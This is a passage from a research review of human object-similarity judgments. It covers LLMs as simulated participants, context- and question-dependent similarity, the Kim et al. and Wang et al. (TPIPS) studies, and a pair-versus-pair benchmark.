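Some companies already sell AI participants for market research, according to *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), and some academics have proposed using them in experiments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues against this, partly because different models can give substantially different answers to the same questions.

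The evidence also favours using real participants for object similarity judgments. The best model in the table matched 56.63% of choices before fine-tuning, while dimensions fitted to human data predict about 64%. For photographs that nobody has judged, a vision network fitted to existing human choices is probably a better substitute than a chat model. Similarities predicted from CLIP correlated at 0.858 with new human choices about 48 objects. In a separate test with 48 objects, the correlation for Qwen2.5-VL 7B was 0.733 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.809 after fine-tuning.

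Asking one model the same question 40 times also differs from asking 40 people. At a low temperature, the model should give nearly the same answer every time. A higher temperature could produce a 60–40 split like one found among people, but each simulated participant would then answer inconsistently, while real people seem to hold fairly steady views. Prompts that describe different kinds of people might produce more realistic variation, but researchers would need answers from such people to check it.

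Simulated answers are especially unsuitable as a reference for testing other models, because a high score might mean only that two models learned from similar data. They are more useful for piloting a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) runs pilot experiments with simulated participants and uses the models' reasoning to check whether different demographic groups might interpret a question differently. In a triplet study, such a pilot could reveal an ambiguous instruction or a hard-to-recognise photograph before thousands of people see it.

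## Judgments that depend on context and on the question asked, 2026

SPoSE, VICE and most of the network comparisons assume that each pair of objects has one similarity. But people may group a tomato with a glass of milk in one trial and not in the next, or group objects differently when asked about colour instead of use. If so, no single number per pair can be right. Work published in 2026 tests this with context images, specific instructions and named aspects of pictures.

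### What one number per pair can explain

People's answers can change with the third object even if the similarity between each pair of objects is fixed. In the example from Zheng and colleagues, people might group the tomato with the milk if the third object is a table, but not if it is wine. Similarities of 3 for milk and wine, 2 for tomato and milk, and 1 for every other pair predict both answers. With these values, the wine changes the answer because it matches the milk better than the tomato does.

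Ruling out fixed similarities takes at least three answers. Suppose people pair a chick with a parrot rather than a tractor, with a tractor rather than a lemon, and with a lemon rather than a parrot. If similarities were fixed, the first two answers would make the chick more similar to the parrot than to the lemon, which contradicts the third. But if each answer comes from a different person, the contradiction may only reflect disagreement between people. A convincing test would need many answers to each of the three triplets, and the repeated THINGS triplets are random, so they almost never form such a set.

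Zheng and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that averaging over many third objects, which stand in for many situations, gives a stable general similarity. The prediction scores support this for random triplets, because models that give each pair of objects a single similarity come within about four points of the THINGS noise ceiling. That ceiling is calculated from repeated answers to identical triplets, so it already includes any effect of the third object. Letting the third object change the similarities could therefore improve the scores by only about those four points. Mahner and colleagues discarded the third object before fitting and lost almost nothing.

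However, the average doesn't show how a pair's similarity varies with the third object. Suppose people group one pair in half of all trials whatever the third object is, and group another pair in 90% of trials when the third object is a tool but 10% when it is a food. If half of the third objects are tools and half are foods, both pairs get a similarity of 0.5.

The average also hides differences in how people interpret the question. *VICE*, by Muttenthaler and colleagues, gives the example of a chef, who may classify foods differently from other people. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, one of the 16 participants reported arranging the objects by shape instead of category, and the result was closer to simple models of image features than to the other participants' arrangements.

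### When the question changes

Changing the question is a more direct challenge, because the three objects can stay the same. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, used a parrot, a chick and a tractor to explain their task to participants. The parrot and the chick are similar concepts because both are birds, but the chick and the tractor belong together in the real world because both are found on farms. Asking which two belong together, instead of which two are similar concepts, therefore changes the odd one out from the tractor to the parrot.

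A model with one similarity per pair must get one of these wrong. The first answer requires

S_parrot,chick > S_chick,tractor

and the second requires the reverse. More data or a better network cannot help, because the model has no way to take the question into account.

A model can produce both answers if the question changes the weight of each dimension, as context does in Nosofsky's account. It would pair the chick with the parrot if being a bird had extra weight, and with the tractor if belonging to a farm did.

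Kim and colleagues asked three versions of the question about 190 THINGS concepts, seven or eight from each of 25 categories. In every version, people selected the most similar pair:

- For appearance, the instructions suggested thinking about size, colour and shape.
- For meaning, they suggested thinking about what each item is used for and how a person would interact with it.
- For context, people chose the two items they would be most likely to find together, and the instructions suggested thinking about where each item is normally found.

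Separate groups judged photographs and written names, which made six tasks. The 695 participants, all undergraduates at the University of Sydney, each did only one task. They gave about 146,000 answers, between 17,170 and 29,750 per task. That is only three to five appearances per pair of objects, so the estimates for individual pairs are rough. The exclusion rule was lenient. It removed people who got more than three of five attention checks wrong, and someone clicking at random would pass about 54% of the time.

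The question affected people's answers more than the format (photographs or words) did. In a map of the six similarity matrices, the photograph and word versions of each question were close together. Judgments of meaning correlated with the division between natural and artificial objects, at 0.48 for photographs and 0.53 for words.

The researchers then compared the matrices with electrical brain activity recorded from the scalps of 46 people in one experiment and 19 in another as they watched rapid streams of the photographs. About 108 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, appearance judgments from photographs began to explain differences in the activity that the other two kinds of judgment could not. Meaning judgments did so from 160 to 184 milliseconds.

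Context judgments also correlated with the activity, but mostly because they overlapped with meaning judgments. Their separate contribution was weak and late, and appeared in only one of the experiments. Whether objects are found in the same place may therefore be less distinct from what they mean than the instructions suggest, at least for these 190 concepts. The viewers also had little reason to think about which objects belong together, because they saw one object at a time while watching for a colour change at the centre of the screen.

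All 190 concepts are in THINGS, so comparing these judgments with the general odd-one-out choices could show which of the three questions people tend to answer when nobody specifies one.

### Adding a context image

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* uses a picture instead of an instruction to set the context. One triplet shows a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the cart and the canoe are both vehicles. With a photograph of a deer as context, people choose the canoe, because the dog and cart photographs both contain animals.

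The researchers used converted ImageNet-HSJ trials, in which the query at the centre of the screen serves as the context image. They used 1,003,759 triplets for training and 125,710 for testing, and kept all triplets from the same original trial in the same set.

Their model has three steps:

1. A vision network gives each of the four images a list of 768 numbers.
2. A transformation that ignores the context adjusts the lists of the three triplet images and scales them to the same length.
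3. A single layer turns the context image's list into a matrix, B_c, which changes how much each feature counts.

The similarity of images i and j in context c is then

S_ij|c = (B_c x_i) · (B_c x_j)

where x_i and x_j are the adjusted lists. During training, penalties keep both changes small, so that the similarities stay close to the network's own. The formula gives the same value if i and j swap places, so it allows for the effect of context that Tversky described but not for asymmetry.

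The researchers tested three networks in their original form and after AligNet training on human-like judgments. The middle column shows the score with step 2 but without context.

| Network | Unmodified | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
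| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Adding the context image raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The abstract's "up to a 15% improvement" is a relative gain, such as the rise from 59.5% to 68.5%.

The way the researchers built the triplets could explain much of this gain. For each triplet, a worker had picked two of the images as most similar to the context image and passed over the third. A model can therefore find the odd one out by rejecting the image least like the context image, without comparing the three with one another.

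The context-sensitive model can learn this shortcut. If B_c is simply the context image's own list, the similarity of two images becomes the product of their similarities to the context image. If those similarities are positive, the product is highest for the two images most like the context image. The researchers acknowledge that the conversion may introduce statistical regularities, but they report no comparison with this simple rule. Their result is good evidence that the context image helps to predict the answers, but weaker evidence that people reweight features as the model does. New odd-one-out choices about the same triplets with different context images would be a better test of reweighting.

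### A million votes on named aspects

Wang and colleagues collected the largest set of judgments in which people answer several questions about the same images. It contains 1,044,495 votes on 24,342 triplets. Each triplet has about ten aspects, including "overall" and others such as "dog pose" or "lighting", which makes 257,391 combinations of a triplet and an aspect.

Random photographs would suit this purpose badly, because one image often differs from the other two in every respect. The researchers therefore generated the images:

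1. A language model turns a caption into three prompts that differ in five to seven ways. For each difference, two prompts match and one stands out, and the instructions tell the model to vary which one it is.
2. An image generator renders the three prompts from the same random starting point.
3. GPT-5.2 examines the pictures, removes aspects that do not visibly vary and adds differences that the prompts did not mention.
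4. Five people drag each aspect's label onto the image that differs most in that respect, or into a "can't tell" bin. They also choose the image that looks most different overall.

The instructions for the first step include an example with three pictures of a golden retriever in a park:

| Aspect | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog pose | lying down | sitting | sitting | Picture 1 |
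| Lighting | sunny | overcast | sunny | Picture 2 |
| Background trees | green | green | orange | Picture 3 |

A model that assigns a single similarity to each pair of images gives the same answer on every row, so it is right on exactly one. Its score of one in three is no better than guessing, even if it predicts overall similarity well.

The researchers discard "can't tell" votes. In the test set, they also remove any aspect for which at least three of the five people gave that answer. The main text of the paper applies this second rule to the whole dataset, but the appendix limits it to the test set and says the models were trained on unfiltered data. The vote counts are consistent with the appendix, since combinations average 4.0 votes in the training data and 4.7 in the test data. If every combination received five answers, nearly a fifth of all answers were "can't tell".

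The researchers recruited workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific and set pay to average $10 an hour. Every session included checks in which two of the three images were identical, and the researchers excluded sessions in which workers failed these checks.

### Current models and the tuned metric

Wang and colleagues used the votes to fine-tune an open Qwen3-VL embedding model with 8 billion parameters. The resulting model, text-prompted image perceptual similarity (TPIPS), takes two images and the name of an aspect and returns a similarity score for that aspect. Training uses the softmax rule to fit these scores to the vote shares.

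They tested commercial models in two ways. In the pairwise test, the model rated two images at a time from 0 to 10 for the named aspect. In the direct test, it saw all three images and picked the odd one out, as people did. A model's score is the average share of votes that match its choice.

| Model | Pairwise | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | – |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 57.6% |
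| Qwen3-VL-8B embedding | 58.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| TPIPS | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Human consensus | 67.5% | 67.5% |

The direct score in the TPIPS row comes from a separate model that the researchers trained to pick from three images. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini have since come out, so these scores do not measure the best current commercial models.

The clearest evidence against a single general measure of similarity comes from DreamSim, which ignores the named aspect. It matched 65.1% of votes on overall similarity but only 50.5% across all aspects. A version of TPIPS fell only from 66.5% to 64.1%, so DreamSim's larger drop is not simply due to the aspect questions being much harder to predict. DreamSim still did far better than the one in three expected by chance, which suggests that in real triplets the same image is often the odd one out for several aspects.

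The human consensus figure is a rate of agreement between votes, not a noise ceiling. The researchers' formula allows the same vote to be drawn twice, so for a 3–2 split it gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, although two different people agree only 40% of the time.

When the repeated draws are removed from the 67.5%, two different people agree roughly 59% of the time, so TPIPS matches a random person more often than another person does. The best possible score on these votes is at least 67.5% and probably higher, so the gap of 2.8 points understates the room for improvement.

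More votes of the same kind would probably add little, since one version of TPIPS scored 62.8% with a fifth of the training data and 64.1% with all of it.

To test whether TPIPS works beyond its own generated images, the researchers collected 16,249 votes on the output of 17 other programs, which edit photographs, combine them, or render scenes and objects from new angles. People chose which of two outputs was closer to a reference in a named respect. TPIPS matched 79.3% of these votes, compared with 73.5% for the unmodified Qwen model and, for GPT-5.4, 73.7% in the pairwise test and 77.9% in the direct one. Human consensus was about 89%, so TPIPS fell much further short of it than on its own generated images.

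TPIPS did only slightly better than the unmodified model on GeneCIS, a test of searching real photographs by a stated condition. It ranked the right image first in 31.4% of searches by attribute, compared with 30.9%, and in 20.0% of searches by object, compared with 18.1%.

TPIPS also doesn't fully separate one aspect from another. When the researchers asked about the number of objects in a picture of two ducks, it gave other pairs of ducks higher scores than pairs of different things. Language models proposed the aspects in its training data, so the questions leave out differences that those models miss.

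### Comparing one pair with another

A triplet can only compare pairs that share an object. It can show whether a cat is more like a dog than like a candelabra, but not whether a cat and a dog are more alike than a knife and a fork. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) showed people two pairs with no object in common and asked them to choose the more similar pair. The format is older than their benchmark. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2007 method for fitting maps to such answers.

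The items were words from an existing language test and one photograph for each word. Li and colleagues paired the words at random, and a trial could show words, photographs or a mixture. They recruited 115 people through social media, and each answered 25 questions, giving 2,875 judgments on 872 different comparisons.

The study tested 12 embedding models, taking the pair with the higher cosine similarity as each model's choice. Seven text models, tested only on words, matched 57% to 69% of human choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Five image–text models, including versions of CLIP, averaged 52% to 57% across the three types of trial. They did best when comparing photographs with each other (59% to 64%) and worst with words alone, where some fell below 50%.

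Interpreting these scores requires knowing how often people agree, and in this benchmark they agreed little more often than chance. On the 161 comparisons with exactly two answers, the two people agreed 52.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. With two options, chance agreement is lowest, at 50%, when answers split evenly. Li and colleagues instead say that the nearly even split here makes chance agreement high, and they attribute such low kappa values partly to this.

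Nearly all of those 161 comparisons must have mixed words and photographs, because the 200 others received nine or ten answers each on average. Agreement was somewhat better on the comparisons with at least six answers, where the variances Li and colleagues report imply that two people agreed roughly 60% of the time.

Agreement may be low because people have no shared scale for comparing the similarity of any two pairs, which would count against a single general similarity. Or the random pairs may be too unrelated to compare, like the random screens that Roads and Love avoided. A test that included pairs with clearly different degrees of similarity could help separate these explanations. Li and colleagues plan to show some of the same comparisons to every participant in their next version, which would at least give a firmer estimate of how much people agree.
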